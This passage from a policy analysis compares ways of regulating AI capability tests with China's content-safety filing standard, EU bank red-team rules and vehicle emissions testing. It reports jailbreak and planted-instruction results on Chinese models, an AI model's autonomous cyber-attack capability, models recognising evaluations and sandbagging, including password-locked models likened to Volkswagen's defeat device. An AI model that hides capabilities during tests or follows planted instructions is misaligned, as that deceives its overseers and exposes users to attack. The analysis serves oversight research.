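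A note in the State Administration for Market Regulation's section on training comes closest to elicitation. It defines a "safety risk test question bank" as questions "capable of causing the target model to produce risky outputs". A provider that applied this definition strictly would have to search, as an attacker would, for questions that make its own model produce such outputs. But the main text mentions the bank only as an example of a technical measure, and the 90% pass mark does not depend on it.

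The same passage suggests using this bank to optimise the model and then testing the model again. METR and the network of ten governments recommend separate questions for training and for the final score, but the standard does not require them. Tuning on the final questions inflates a capability score, but in a content test it makes the model look safer, which helps the provider. Monthly renewal of the bank would limit this effect if the new questions were different enough from the old ones.

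Another difference is that capability testers try to remove refusals, whereas content tests count them as correct when the model ought to refuse.

One sentence in the general provisions of the 2024 document addressed severe risks. It called on providers to be cautious about AI that might deceive humans, copy itself or modify itself, and to pay attention to AI's possible use for writing malware or creating biological or chemical weapons. The document set no test or threshold for these risks. The 2025 standard has no equivalent sentence, though it is much more detailed on almost everything else.

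### Outside tests of Chinese models

The US government has tested several Chinese models after their release. NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks*, published in September 2025, covered three DeepSeek models and four American ones on 19 benchmarks. The testers used a common jailbreak, a technique for getting round a model's refusals. DeepSeek's R1-0528, the most secure of the three, responded to 94% of overtly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the American models. Agents built on R1-0528 were also on average 12 times more likely than those built on the American models to follow malicious instructions planted to divert them from the user's task.

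NIST's 94% figure is not directly comparable to China's requirement that a model refuse at least 95% of the questions it should refuse. The Chinese method does not involve jailbreaks, and NIST did not draw its malicious requests from a bank built on the 31 risks. The Chinese documents also require providers to screen what users type, but a downloaded model does not come with that screening. R1-0528 could have refused 95% of plain questions and still complied with malicious requests under a jailbreak. If so, the Chinese test measured what it was designed to measure, but a pass was poor evidence of how the model would behave under attack.

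The outside tests of censorship come closest to the standard's own subject. When CAISI tested Moonshot AI's Kimi K2 Thinking in November 2025, the model agreed with about 26% of a set of Chinese Communist Party talking points in Chinese and 7% in English. CAISI counted agreement as a defect, but a provider in China has reason to fear disagreement, because "harming the national image" is one of the 31 risks. A difference this large between languages also matters for the pass mark. The 2024 document did not specify the languages of the test questions, while the 2025 reference method calls for questions in every language the service supports.

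The standard does not cover tests of cyber ability. In July 2026, the British and American institutes tested a later Moonshot model, Kimi K3, on a simulated company network (*UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities*, 2026). The attack had 32 steps and would take a human expert about 20 hours. Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average, and in one of ten attempts it completed the attack within 100 million tokens. Its safeguards did not stop it from trying. The simulation had no active defenders, and the best American models reached step 28.5 on average. Still, the institutes concluded that Kimi K3 could attack small, weakly defended company systems on its own if someone directed it to and gave it initial access.

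If one attempt in ten succeeds, a tester who makes three attempts has a 73% chance of never seeing a complete attack. Even a thousand content questions could not have revealed the ability.

Outside tests also have limits as a yardstick. On DeepSeek's own benchmarks, DeepSeek V4 Pro performed about as well as American models released two months earlier, but on the benchmarks CAISI (2026) used, it was about eight months behind. CAISI had committed to its benchmarks in advance and reproduced one of DeepSeek's published results to rule out a faulty set-up. But it gave its agent only 1 million weighted tokens for hacking tasks, and it suggested that differences in prompts, scaffolding and token budget explained why its scores on one coding benchmark were lower than other evaluators'.

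These evaluations show that Chinese developers have released models with abilities and weaknesses that the filing test does not measure. They do not show that any of the models would fail that test, or that the test is bad at measuring what it is meant to measure. The published results do not indicate whether the developers had filed the models, and publishing downloadable model weights is not the same as offering a service to the Chinese public. A fair trial of the standard would take one filed service, repeat the 1,000 questions, and then run them again with jailbreaks.

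In a joint report published in November 2026, the US House Homeland Security Committee (2026) drew the broader conclusion that the behaviour and security of Chinese models can differ "in ways ordinary evaluations may not detect". The committee is making a case against relying on Chinese technology, but ordinary evaluations can also miss things in American models.

### The 40-task dispute under China's standard

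Suppose the developer in the invented dispute offers its model to the public in China. It drew 1,000 questions, the model answered 930 acceptably, and both refusal rates were within the limits. The regulator then finds that the model solves 24 of 40 hacking tasks, whereas the developer's test found that it solved 8.

The filing test does not depend on either score. The developer met its numerical thresholds and would have met them without running a hacking test. The regulator's best argument under the 2025 standard would be the duty to deal promptly with safety issues that emerge while the service is running. That argument could lead to new safeguards, but it would not show that the earlier testing was inadequate.

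Suppose instead that China applied the same format to cyber capability, with at least 1,000 tasks and safeguards required at scores of 50% or more. The larger sample would remove one of the developer's arguments, because a score of 60% on 1,000 tasks has a 95% confidence interval of roughly 57% to 63%, which no longer includes the threshold. At the €5 per million tokens assumed earlier, the run would cost €50,000 with 10 million tokens per attempt and €500,000 with 100 million. Finding the tasks would be harder. CAISI's collection of difficult hacking challenges has 285, and ExploitBench, the exploit benchmark used on Kimi K3, has 41, each based on a real flaw in the software that runs JavaScript in the Chrome browser. Nobody could replace 1,000 tasks like these every month. Unless the rule also fixed the token budget, the developer would still choose 10 million tokens per attempt.

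The limit on unnecessary refusals would be easier to adapt to capability tests. A regulator could declare a test invalid if more than 5% of the attempts ended in a refusal. If the model refused in 6 of the developer's 40 attempts, or 15%, the developer would have to repeat the test with a version that refuses less. An official could check the refusal rate from the logs in an afternoon.

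## The EU's rules on red-team tests of banks

The EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA), which has applied since 17 January 2025, requires the most important banks and some other financial firms to have a team of hired attackers try to break into their systems at least every three years. EU financial law sets how long the team must spend on the test and how much experience it must have, whereas China's standard sets how many questions a provider must put to its model. DORA is the closest legal precedent for a minimum amount of adversarial testing.

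A red team is a group of testers who play the attacker. An ordinary penetration test looks for technical weaknesses, often in one system at a time, while a red team attempts a complete attack that targets staff and procedures as well as software. It might trick an employee into giving away a password, use it to enter the network, and move from there to the payment system while customers are using it. The defenders, called the blue team, don't know about the test, because knowing would make them more alert than usual. Only a small control team at the bank knows, and it refers to the test by a code name.

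Articles 26 and 27 of DORA set out the basic duties, and Springlex's *Advanced testing of ICT tools, systems and processes based on TLPT* (2022) reproduces Article 26. The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2025/1190* (2025) gives the details. Both DORA and the regulation draw on TIBER-EU, a framework for red-team tests that the European Central Bank (ECB) first published in 2018 and that national authorities can choose to adopt. The ECB's *TIBER-EU SSM Implementation Guide* (2025), written for the large banks it supervises, describes the law as the "what" and the framework as the "how". Only the law is binding, but the ECB thought it would be challenging to run tests using the legal standard alone, according to A&O Shearman's *European Central Bank Publishes Paper on TIBER-EU*. This division suits a fast-moving subject because the ECB can update the framework, as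 it did in January 2025, without waiting for a new law.

The tests are mandatory for systemically important banks, payment firms that handled more than €150 billion in each of the previous two years, and several other kinds of firm, such as central counterparties. An authority can exempt a firm whose importance and risks do not justify a test.

### A test from notification to remediation

| Stage | Time | Official control |
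|---|---|---|
| Scoping | Up to 6 months from notification | The authority approves the scope |
| Threat intelligence | About 4 weeks, from experience | The authority approves the report and its scenarios |
| Attack | At least 12 weeks | The authority approves the plan and has a say in when the attack ends |
| Reports and replay | Up to 10 weeks after the attack | The authority checks that the reports are complete |
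| Summary and remediation plan | Up to 8 weeks after that check | The authority approves the summary |

During scoping, the bank lists its critical functions, chooses which to test and explains why it left out the others. For each system in scope, it proposes "flags", the targets the testers will try to reach. In a payment system, a flag might be the ability to change a stored account number.

The bank also hires two teams. An outside red team needs a manager with at least five years' experience in penetration and red-team testing, and at least two more testers with two years each. Together they must have taken part in at least five earlier assignments. A separate team, always from outside the bank, collects the threat intelligence and must meet similar criteria. Article 27, as quoted in Hannes Snellman's *Digital operational resilience testing*, also requires testers to be "of the highest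 suitability and reputability", which is much harder to check than a CV. The largest banks must always use outside testers, while other firms may use their own staff for two tests out of three. In exceptional circumstances, a bank can hire outside teams that fall short of the criteria if it takes and records measures to reduce the extra risk.

The intelligence team looks for leaked passwords, look-alike web domains and vulnerable software, and works out who is most likely to attack the bank and how. It then proposes scenarios with different attackers and methods. The head of the control team chooses at least three, and one of these may involve an attack that nobody has seen yet.

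Article 11(5) of the delegated regulation sets the 12-week minimum for the attack. The length must also be proportionate to the scope of the test and the complexity of the bank. The bank, both outside teams and the authority's test managers must agree on the end date, so a bank whose test has a wide scope can't simply stop at 12 weeks. The testers report on progress at least once a week.

If the testers get stuck, the control team can give them a "leg-up", such as access to the internal network, so that they can attempt the later stages and the bank can learn what would happen if an intruder got that far. If the blue team discovers the test and there is no other option, the authority may let attackers and defenders continue the test together openly for a limited period, which counts towards the 12 weeks.

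After the attack, the two teams replay it together. The remediation plan gives the cause of each weakness, the proposed fix and the staff responsible for it. A bank that used all the time allowed and ran the shortest possible attack would finish about 60 weeks after the notification, not counting the authority's approval time.

### Fixed effort, new attacks

The regulation specifies the length of the attack, the testers' experience and the number of scenarios, but not the attacks themselves. A list of attack methods written in 2025 would be out of date by a bank's second test in 2028, so each bank pays for new research before each test. The ECB tells testers to combine the methods of several relevant attackers rather than simply copy past scenarios (*TIBER-EU Framework*, 2025).

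Under the EU Code, an AI developer writes the risk scenarios that determine which attackers its testers have to match. A bank can choose among scenarios, but an outside team proposes them and an official has to approve the report that contains them, so a bank could get an easy test only if both accepted it.

The 12-week minimum is a weaker control than it first appears, because it sets calendar time and the regulation does not require testers to work full time. Three full-time testers would put in 36 weeks of work between them, or about 1,440 hours. The European Commission based the figure of 12 weeks on experience with TIBER-EU and gave no data on how much testers find in week 12 compared with week 6. Automation weakens this minimum less than it would have weakened the EU's abandoned hours target, because a team that works faster with AI agents still has to keep testing until week 12.

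### What the attestation proves

At the end, the authority issues an attestation that the test met the legal requirements. The attestation records the dates, the functions in scope, the length of the attack in calendar days, whether the bank used its own testers, and the documents the authority examined. It does not have to record whether the testers reached any of their flags.

The attestation therefore proves that a proper test took place, not that the bank is secure. A bank can receive one even if the testers reached every flag, and it can be refused one if its defenders knew about the test in advance, even if they kept the testers out. The ECB wrote in its framework that a test does not result in a "pass or fail". Article 26 also keeps the bank fully responsible for the impact of the test and gives an attested bank no defence against customers who lose money in a later attack.

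The attestation's main use is mutual recognition, without which a bank with branches in five countries might have to go through five tests. Under the delegated regulation, the authority in the bank's home country normally leads one test, and authorities in the other countries have 20 working days to ask to take part or observe. They can then rely on the attestation instead of ordering their own tests. This works because they all accept the same method, even if they disagree on how secure a bank should be.

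An official can refuse the attestation if, for example, somebody compromised the test through gross negligence or the testers repeatedly failed to do their job. The ECB can also stop a test and make the bank repeat it. Its test managers must warn the bank when they see a risk of this, so the bank usually has a chance to correct the problem during the test.

Even this carefully prepared regulation appears to contain a drafting error. The attestation must disclose whether the bank used "Article 5(3), second subparagraph", but Article 5 has no third paragraph. The drafters probably meant the exception in Article 7(2) for testers who lack the required experience. An official can work that out, and the EU can correct such errors by publishing a corrigendum in its Official Journal.

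### Experience and criticism

Supervisors have several years of experience with these tests. The Dutch markets supervisor (AFM) has overseen TIBER tests with the Dutch central bank since 2021, according to its *DORA update 5*. Outsiders can learn little from this experience because testers need permission to disclose results and the reports go to the bank and its supervisors. The regulation gives no figures for the cost of a test or how often testers succeed.

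Supervisors acknowledge several limits of these tests. The ECB points out that real attackers may have months to prepare and can ignore the law, while the people who prepare a test have limited time and money and must act legally. Leg-ups partly make up for this. A bank's own testers know what its security systems can detect, which makes the attack less realistic. Tests can also crash live systems or damage data. The Austrian supervisor, the FMA, calls the tests "very resource-intensive" in *DORA* and expects little benefit from including small subsidiaries that share their parent's computer systems.

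Another difficulty is that the same test is supposed to help a bank learn and to inform its supervision. The Commission strongly encourages authorities not to let test managers supervise the same bank during a test, unless the authority is short of staff or expertise. But the bank's supervisors receive the results afterwards, so the bank has some reason to prefer a narrow scope, although the authority has to approve it.

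### What carries over to AI models

Time is a useful measure for a bank because its testers have to search a network, wait for somebody to open an email and move slowly enough to avoid detection. Testing a model involves much less waiting. A hundred agents can attempt a task in parallel, and the token budget may run out long before the 12 weeks do. Twelve weeks is three times the 20 business days that the EU Code gives as an example, but a developer could use all of it on attempts limited to 10 million tokens and never see what the model does with 100 million. A version of the rule for AI would also need either a minimum amount of computing power or a duty to keep raising the budget until scores stop rising.

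The rule on experience would need changing too. Almost no managers in 2026 have five years' experience of eliciting AI agents, because few people were building such agents five years ago, and attacking company networks is a different skill. The requirement of five earlier assignments would be more useful, since a good evaluator can complete several in a year.

Leg-ups are probably the best idea to borrow. In the British and American test of Kimi K3, the model reached step 17 of a 32-step attack on average. Testers could restart it at step 18 to see whether it could complete the later steps once past a difficult one. As in the bank tests, they would have to report the help they gave, so that nobody mistook an assisted success for an unassisted one. The ECB says testers should not ask the bank to disable security controls, because those controls are part of what they are testing. Capability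 tests would have to drop that limit, because they need a version of the model with its refusals removed.

The incentives also differ. A bank suffers if criminals find a weakness that its testers missed, and the test has no pass mark. An AI developer that finds a dangerous capability may have to delay a release, while much of the harm from missing it would fall on other people. The bank rules rely on cooperation between the firm and the authority, which may be too much to expect when a high score could delay a release. But for the same reason, having an official approve each step would be more valuable in AI testing.

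A 60-week procedure could not run before every release, because developers release new models much more often. It might work better as a periodic inspection of a developer's testing department, using one of its current models. The regulation also calls for a test manager and at least one alternate for each test, which would be feasible with about ten developers of the most advanced models but difficult with a hundred.

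### The 40-task dispute under the bank rules

If rules like DORA's had applied to the developer in the invented dispute, outside testers would have run the 40 cyber tasks, and an official would have approved their plan, including the budget of 10 million tokens per attempt, before testing began. The model solved 8 tasks in the developer's test and 24 in the regulator's later one, which used a newer harness and 100 million tokens. The later result would then cast doubt on a plan the regulator had accepted, so the regulator could hardly call the developer negligent for following it.

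The larger budget might well have come up during the test, though. Suppose again that half of the 32 failures happened because the agent ran out of tokens. The testers would have had to report their progress every week, and more tokens would have been an obvious leg-up. If the old harness solves 22 tasks with 100 million tokens, the testers had 12 weeks to find that out, for about €20,000. If they never tried the larger budget, the weekly reports would show whether they failed to mention the problem or the official failed to act on it.

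If the old harness solves only 9 tasks with the larger budget, the developer would keep its attestation even though the model would still be dangerous with the newer harness. The next regular test could be more than two years away. The authority could order an earlier one, but it would need a separate power to require safeguards in the meantime, such as the one the Commission has under the AI Act. The attestation would also not show whether 20% was a safe score, because the bank rules have no equivalent of the developer's 50% threshold.

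The developer might also have concealed a trial run in which the score was still rising at 10 million tokens. The delegated regulation has no procedure for withdrawing an attestation. But the attestation lists the documents the authority examined, so the regulator could show that it never received that run's results.

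## Vehicle emissions tests and real driving

The bank rules fix how long testers must attack but let them choose the attacks. The EU's old emissions test for cars, by contrast, prescribed a car's speed for every second, and carmakers knew exactly what the test involved years in advance. The official fuel figures gradually diverged from what drivers used, and researchers could show how large the gap was because anyone can measure fuel use.

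A maker needs type approval, official confirmation that a car model meets the rules, before it can sell the model in the EU. To test emissions, a laboratory runs the car on rollers and analyses its exhaust. Carbon dioxide (CO2) depends on how much fuel the car burns, and it counts towards an average target for all the cars a maker sells. Nitrogen oxides (NOx), which damage the lungs, have a limit for each car. The gap between CO2 figures in the test and on the road came largely from lawful optimisation, whereas the Volkswagen scandal involved illegal software that lowered NOx during the test.

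### The old laboratory cycle

The New European Driving Cycle (NEDC) lasted about 20 minutes and covered 11 km at an average of roughly 34 km/h. It had four identical urban parts and one faster part that represented driving outside town. The car accelerated gently, taking 26 seconds to reach 50 km/h. It stood still for almost a quarter of the time, so a system that switches off the engine at a standstill saved more fuel in the test than it would for most drivers. Such systems were legal, and they do save some fuel on the road.

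Makers also had a lot of freedom in preparing the car. They could test at the warm end of the permitted 20 to 30 °C range, with a fully charged battery and the air conditioning off. They measured air and rolling resistance with a well-prepared car on a track of their choice, and set the rollers to match. They could then declare a CO2 value up to 4% below the measured one. Ten choices that each lower the official figure by 3% together lower it by about 26%, and a car that gains nothing from them on the road then emits 36% more than its official figure.

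In *From Laboratory to Road* (2016), the International Council on Clean Transportation (ICCT), a non-profit research organisation, compared official CO2 figures with fuel records from drivers, leasing companies and fuel cards for about 1 million vehicles in seven countries. It found that in 2001 new cars emitted about 9% more CO2 on the road than in the official test, and in 2015 about 42% more. According to the ICCT, drivers got less than half of the savings that makers had reported since 2001.

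The gap more than doubled between 2009 and 2015. The EU had adopted its CO2 targets for new cars in 2009 (Díaz, Tietge and Dornoff, *On the way to 'real-world' CO2 values*, 2026). The timing fits the idea that makers optimised harder once the official figure decided whether they met a target, but does not prove it. The size of the gap depends on whose fuel records researchers use. A later edition, ICCT's *From Laboratory to Road* (2019), gave 8% for 2001 and 39% for 2017 and found that the gap had stabilised after 2015. Díaz and colleagues used records from a single German website where drivers log their fuel, and put the gap at 4% in 2001 and 37% in 2016. All three series show the same steep rise.

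### Volkswagen and the meaning of "defeat device"

EU law has banned defeat devices in cars of this generation since 2007. Regulation 715/2007 defines a defeat device as a part of the design that senses conditions such as temperature or speed in order to change how the emission controls work, making them less effective in normal use. It allows a few exceptions, including one for devices needed to protect the engine from damage or accident.

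Volkswagen's diesel software recognised the laboratory test and kept NOx emissions low during it. On the road that function was off, and the cars emitted far more NOx, according to an English judgment of April 2020 (Courts and Tribunals Judiciary, 2020). Researchers at West Virginia University, working for the ICCT, drove cars fitted with portable instruments on American roads and found that one Volkswagen emitted NOx at 15 to 35 times the US limit. In September 2015 the US regulator made the manipulation public, and Volkswagen admitted that the software was a defeat device under US law. By December 2020 the scandal had cost the company more than €30 billion, according to BNN Bloomberg's *Volkswagen Risks Diesel Claims Across EU After Top Court Ruling* (2020).

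That month the EU's Court of Justice interpreted the European definition for the first time, in case C-693/18. The dispute began with a French investigation into a maker that the Court called only "X". Software in X's vehicles detected the approval test and opened a valve further, which sent more exhaust gas back into the engine and lowered NOx. X argued that using the valve less on the road kept the engine clean. The Court held that a maker may not install a device that systematically improves emission control during approval tests, and that preventing the engine from ageing or clogging up does not justify one (Court of Justice of the European Union, *Communiqué de presse n° 170/20*, 2020). The device remains illegal even if the same improvement occasionally appears in normal driving (Sidley, *European Court of Justice Ruling on Defeat Devices in Diesel Vehicles*, 2021). Otherwise a maker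 could defend itself by pointing to a few minutes of ordinary driving that resembled the test.

In July 2022 the Court went further and treated software that cleaned exhaust gas less outside a range of 15 to 33 °C as a defeat device. Such software doesn't need to detect the test, because the laboratory temperature is always within that range. In a later case the Court repeated that a maker can justify a defeat device only if the device is strictly necessary to avoid "immediate risks" of damage or accident, according to Agence Europe's *Dieselgate, CJEU confirms that an approved environmental association is entitled to challenge*.

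Courts still disagree on where optimisation ends and cheating begins. On 10 July 2026 the High Court in London ruled on 20 sample diesel cars from several makers, in litigation covering about 1.6 million claims. Judge Sara Cockerill rejected the claimants' argument that a car's emissions should barely differ in and out of the test. She limited the term "defeat device" to devices with an "intentional and/or impermissible purpose" of making the controls work differently when they sense the test cycle, as Dawn's *Carmakers win first round in lawsuits over diesel emissions* (2026) reported. She found no such device in the Ford, Renault and Nissan cars, but found one type in some Mercedes cars and another in some Peugeot and Citroën cars.

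The claimants' lawyers called the judge's reading much narrower than the one used elsewhere in Europe. According to Mondaq's *Dieselgate England* (2026), she also recorded what she would have decided under a broader test, because she expected an appeal. The judgment is 300 pages long, and the parties filed 10,000 pages of expert reports, although nobody disputed that the cars had passed the laboratory test.

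### A new cycle, road tests and the tolerance factors

The EU replaced the NEDC with the Worldwide harmonized Light vehicles Test Procedure (WLTP), which became compulsory for new models in September 2017 and for nearly all new cars a year later. The new test cycle lasts 30 minutes instead of 20, has higher speeds and less time standing still, and comes with stricter rules on preparing the car. In 2018, when cars approved under both tests were on sale, the ICCT found that the gap between test results and real driving was 33% for the old test and 8% for the new one. The ICCT had been documenting the gap in published comparisons since 2012, about five years before the replacement began.

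For NOx, the EU added tests on public roads, with instruments attached to the exhaust. The route and traffic vary, so software can't simply follow a known speed pattern, although the rules still limit conditions such as temperature and altitude. The European Commission also let cars exceed the legal limit in the road test, up to a multiple called the "conformity factor". The limit for diesel cars was 80 mg/km, so a temporary factor of 2.1 allowed 168 mg/km on the road, and a later factor of 1.5 allowed 120 mg/km. The Commission's reasons included the uncertainty of portable instruments and the time carmakers needed to adapt.

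Paris, Brussels and Madrid challenged the factors because they wanted to restrict polluting cars and thought the regulation prevented it. In December 2018 the EU's General Court annulled the factors, ruling that the Commission had no power to change a limit set by the legislature. The court kept them in force for up to a year so that the EU could replace them.

Germany, Hungary and the Commission appealed, and in January 2022 the Court of Justice set the judgment aside. It held that the cities could not bring the case because the regulation did not directly concern them. EU type-approval rules stop member states from blocking the sale of approved cars, but a city can still limit where people drive them, including by banning them from its centre (Court of Justice of the European Union's *Press Release No 2/22* (2022)). The Court therefore never decided whether the Commission was entitled to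 set the factors.

The EU's other fix was to measure cars' fuel use after they are sold. Since 2021, new cars with a combustion engine have carried devices that record their fuel use and the distance they travel. The Commission compares these records with the official values to calculate the "real-world gap", as the European Environment Agency explains. The Agency's latest dataset, published on 3 September 2026, covers 9.9 million cars and vans.

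| New cars, by year of registration | CO2 on the road, compared with the official WLTP figure |
|---|---|
| Petrol, 2021 | 23.7% higher |
| Diesel, 2021 | 18.1% higher |
| Combustion cars, including ordinary hybrids, 2023 | 19% higher |
| Plug-in hybrids, 2023 | 401% higher |
| Plug-in hybrids, 2024 | About 500% higher |

The 2021 figures are the Commission's, as reported in Agence Europe's *CO2 emissions from cars around 20% higher in real-life conditions*. Díaz and colleagues calculated the 2023 figures from the same kind of data. The 2024 figure comes from *Plug-in hybrids emit six times, on average, what official tests claim*, by the campaign group Transport & Environment, which used the September dataset. For combustion cars registered in 2021, Díaz and colleagues found a gap of 18%. This is below both of the Commission's figures for that year, probably because they processed and grouped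 the data differently. Drivers on the German website reported only 11% to 12%. The size of the gap is therefore open to some dispute, even though millions of devices record the data.

Plug-in hybrids have an engine and a battery that owners can charge from the mains. The huge gap between their official and real emissions comes mostly from the rules' assumption about how much of the distance people drive on the battery. Suppose a car emits 160 g/km on the engine and nothing on the battery. If the rules assume that people drive 85% of the distance on the battery, the official value is 24 g/km. If the owner drives only 30% of the distance on the battery, the car emits 112 g/km. In the 2024 data, plug-in hybrids averaged 24 g/km officially and 145 g/km on the road, while ordinary combustion cars averaged 169 g/km on the road.

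The EU tightened the assumption in 2025 and planned to tighten it again in 2027. Carmakers lobbied against the 2027 change, and a draft in the European Parliament would suspend future corrections, according to electrive's *ICCT study finds high CO₂ emissions from modern plug-in hybrids* (2026). Companies had planned their products around the assumption, which made it hard to correct even with good data. The same could happen to a token budget that has been used for years to decide which models need expensive safeguards.

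Carmakers can also have an incentive to inflate their test results. The EU set its targets for 2025 and 2030 as percentage cuts from each maker's earlier results under the WLTP. Transport & Environment warned in *Ending the cheating and collusion* that a maker could inflate those earlier results to make the later cuts easier. It calculated that adding 10 g/km to them would wipe out more than half of the fuel savings expected by 2025. The EU Code's comparison with a "safe reference model" has a similar weakness, because a developer that elicits the older model thoroughly and its successor lazily will find the successor no more dangerous.

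### Models that recognise a test

Volkswagen's software identified the test from signs such as the position of the steering wheel, which hardly moves when a car is on rollers. AI models can also pick up signs of a test. Needham and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated*, gave models 1,000 prompts and transcripts, some from tests and some from real use, and asked them which were which. They scored each model by the chance that it would rate a random test item as more test-like than a random real one, so guessing gives 0.5. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 0.83 and people scored 0.92. Both did better on transcripts of agents at work than on ordinary chats.

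More capable models have since made the problem more pressing. In its February 2026 system card for Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic reported that Apollo Research had seen the model often remark that it was probably being tested. Apollo concluded that it could not learn much about the model's alignment (whether the model behaves as its developer intends) without substantial further experiments.

A model that recognises a test does not necessarily perform differently in it. Anthropic found some evidence of a link in 2025, when Claude Sonnet 4.5 sometimes behaved worse after researchers suppressed its internal representations of being tested. But that experiment measured conduct, such as deceiving a user, whereas a dangerous-capability test measures whether the model can solve a task. Apollo's finding that GPT-5.3-Codex sometimes sandbagged on biology and chemistry questions is more relevant.

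A developer could also build the equivalent of Volkswagen's software on purpose. In *AI Sandbagging*, van der Weij and colleagues (2024) trained models to hide dangerous knowledge unless the prompt contained a password. The models scored poorly on tests of that knowledge without the password and recovered most of their ability with it. A developer who did this to its own product would have made a defeat device almost literally. With ordinary test recognition, there may be no one to blame, since a model can learn it in training without anyone intending it. Both the Court of Justice and the English High Court defined defeat devices partly by their purpose. A court could examine what Volkswagen's engineers intended, but it would have trouble finding a purpose behind behavior that nobody designed.

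A rule for models would therefore work better if it were based on the effect, for example by capping the difference between a model's score on an ordinary test and its score when the tester has removed the signs of testing. The claimants in London wanted something similar for cars. The judge rejected it as a reading of the existing law, but a legislature could still choose it for models.

The analogy is weakest on measurement. Road instruments measure a car's NOx directly, so a low reading on a representative drive is good evidence that the car is clean. A low score in a second AI test may only mean that the second tester also failed to elicit the capability. The fuel monitors work because regulators want to know the average driver's consumption. The concern with dangerous capabilities is the most that a few skilled and determined people could get out of a model, and data from millions of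 ordinary conversations would reveal little about that. Developers can monitor use through their own services, but not use of downloaded models.

### What the fixed test did for disputes

The NEDC made it clear who had passed. A maker ran the cycle, the authority checked the result, and the approval was valid throughout the EU, without argument over whether the test had been hard enough. This certainty helped small makers and small countries. It also made the fraud easier to prove, because investigators could compare the software with a known speed pattern. A vague duty to keep emissions "adequately low" would have given Volkswagen more room to argue that its settings were a technical choice.

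But the certainty also hid the gap between official and actual fuel use. Governments taxed cars by the official figure, buyers used it to compare models, and makers counted it towards their targets. The procedure gave none of them a reason to ask how much fuel the cars actually used. The ICCT and a university, working outside the procedure, found the gap with fuel records and instruments. Even the better test has not closed it. Between 2018 and 2023, the average official CO2 figure for new cars, excluding zero-emission ones, fell by 16%, while their estimated emissions on the road fell by 1%, according to Díaz and colleagues.

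Passing the test also did not protect Volkswagen, because the ban on defeat devices applied separately. If approval had been a complete defence, the company could have avoided paying €30 billion. A law that prescribes an elicitation protocol needs an equivalent ban, and outsiders need enough access to discover a breach.

### The 40-task dispute under a fixed cycle

Suppose the law had prescribed every detail of the developer's test, including its harness, 40 tasks and 10 million tokens per attempt. The developer's 8 solutions would then be the official result, and the model would be approved for release without special safeguards. The regulator's 24 solutions, from a newer harness with 100 million tokens, would be equivalent to a car's emissions measured on the road. They would be a reason to change the test, but not to penalise the developer unless it had cheated.

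The missing run can't rule out that the model solved fewer tasks because it recognised the test. The earlier conclusion was that the newer harness is technically better if the old one solves only 9 tasks with 100 million tokens. But the model may also have recognised the old harness, particularly if the law had prescribed it and descriptions of it had spread across the internet and into training data. The parties could check this by removing obvious signs, such as file names that mention a benchmark, and running the old harness again with 10 million tokens. This would cost €2,000 at the assumed token price. If the model now solves 18 tasks instead of 8, recognition probably accounts for much of the gap.

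The regulator would then look for a cause. Training records might show that the developer had taught the model to underperform in this harness, in which case the developer should lose any protection the protocol gave. If the records don't show this, the developer followed the law and the test failed. The developer's position would be weaker under the EU Code, because the Code requires it to minimise the risk of deception in tests, and a €2,000 check is a modest expectation.

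A regulator that copied the tolerance factors would also have to check the resulting thresholds. With a factor of 1.5, the developer's threshold of 50% would become 75% in the realistic re-test, and the model would pass with its score of 60%. With a factor of 2.1, the threshold would be 105%, so no model could fail.

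## How fast a fixed AI test goes out of date: GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3

The old European car test drifted away from real driving over more than a decade. When OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, ARC Prize, the foundation behind the ARC-AGI benchmarks, ran the model on ARC-AGI-3 in two harnesses. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports a score of 62.7% in one and 99.9% in the other.

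ARC-AGI-3 is a set of simple puzzle games without instructions, so players have to work out the rules and goal by trying things. People can solve all of them. The score depends on how many actions a model needs compared with a typical human player. No law uses this test, and it doesn't measure dangerous capabilities, but the result shows how much a prescribed harness can affect a score.

### One model in two harnesses

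ARC Prize's Standard harness gives every company's model the same minimal interface. It supplies everything needed to solve a game, but only the notes the model chooses to write carry forward. The Provider Adapter harness uses memory features that OpenAI built for its own models. It keeps the model's private reasoning from one request to the next, in a form that ARC Prize can't read. When a conversation gets too long, it also replaces the older part with a summary, a process called compaction.

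Five weeks earlier, OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) had explained that without these features, the official harness discarded GPT-5.6 Sol's reasoning after every action and dropped the oldest messages once the history passed 175,000 characters. Sol therefore had to work out each game again at every move. With both features on, the unchanged model went from 13.3% to 38.3% on the public games and used a sixth of the output tokens. OpenAI had an interest in a higher score, but ARC Prize's own runs of Astra support the same conclusion. Neither organisation published a score with only one feature on, so it is unclear how much each contributed.

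ARC Prize uses the Standard result for like-for-like comparisons because all providers face the same conditions. It also believes that a future artificial general intelligence should be able to solve the games through such a plain interface. Its adapter instead measures how well a model does with the tools its own developer designed for it. ARC Prize now publishes both results, labeled, on its leaderboard.

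If a law had prescribed the Standard harness, Astra's recorded score would have been 62.7%. If that law had required safeguards for scores of 75% or higher, Astra would have been released without them, although any customer of OpenAI's API can switch on the two features that produced 99.9%. A Standard-only test would probably not have satisfied the EU Code, which requires testers to match the model's expected use, because OpenAI uses both features in ChatGPT and in Codex, its coding agent.

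Specifying the harness alone doesn't determine the score, because developers can also set how much a model reasons before it acts. In the Standard harness, Astra scored 17.5% at low effort, 35.2% with no reasoning and 62.7% at maximum effort. A law that named the harness but not the reasoning setting would have let the developer submit the 17.5% score. The setting hardly mattered in the adapter. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that Astra with no reasoning in the adapter (96.7%) beat Astra at maximum effort in the Standard harness by 34 points.

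A minimum spend would have worked no better. The most expensive Standard run cost $49,791 and scored 35.2%, while the 99.9% run cost $18,817.

Press reports compared Astra's 99.9% with Sol's 7.8%, which came from the Standard harness. TNW admitted making this mistake. The fair comparison is Astra's 62.7% with Sol's 7.8%, which is still a large jump in a few months. An official who compares a developer's new filing with last year's could easily make the same mistake if the files don't record the harness.

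Other companies' models may improve just as much with a different harness. Strands Agents, which makes an open-source harness, claims that Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 scored 99.95% with it, compared with 30.16% on the leaderboard. This is a vendor's claim about its own product, and the comparison is fair only if both runs used the same games.

### Tests that become too easy or prove faulty

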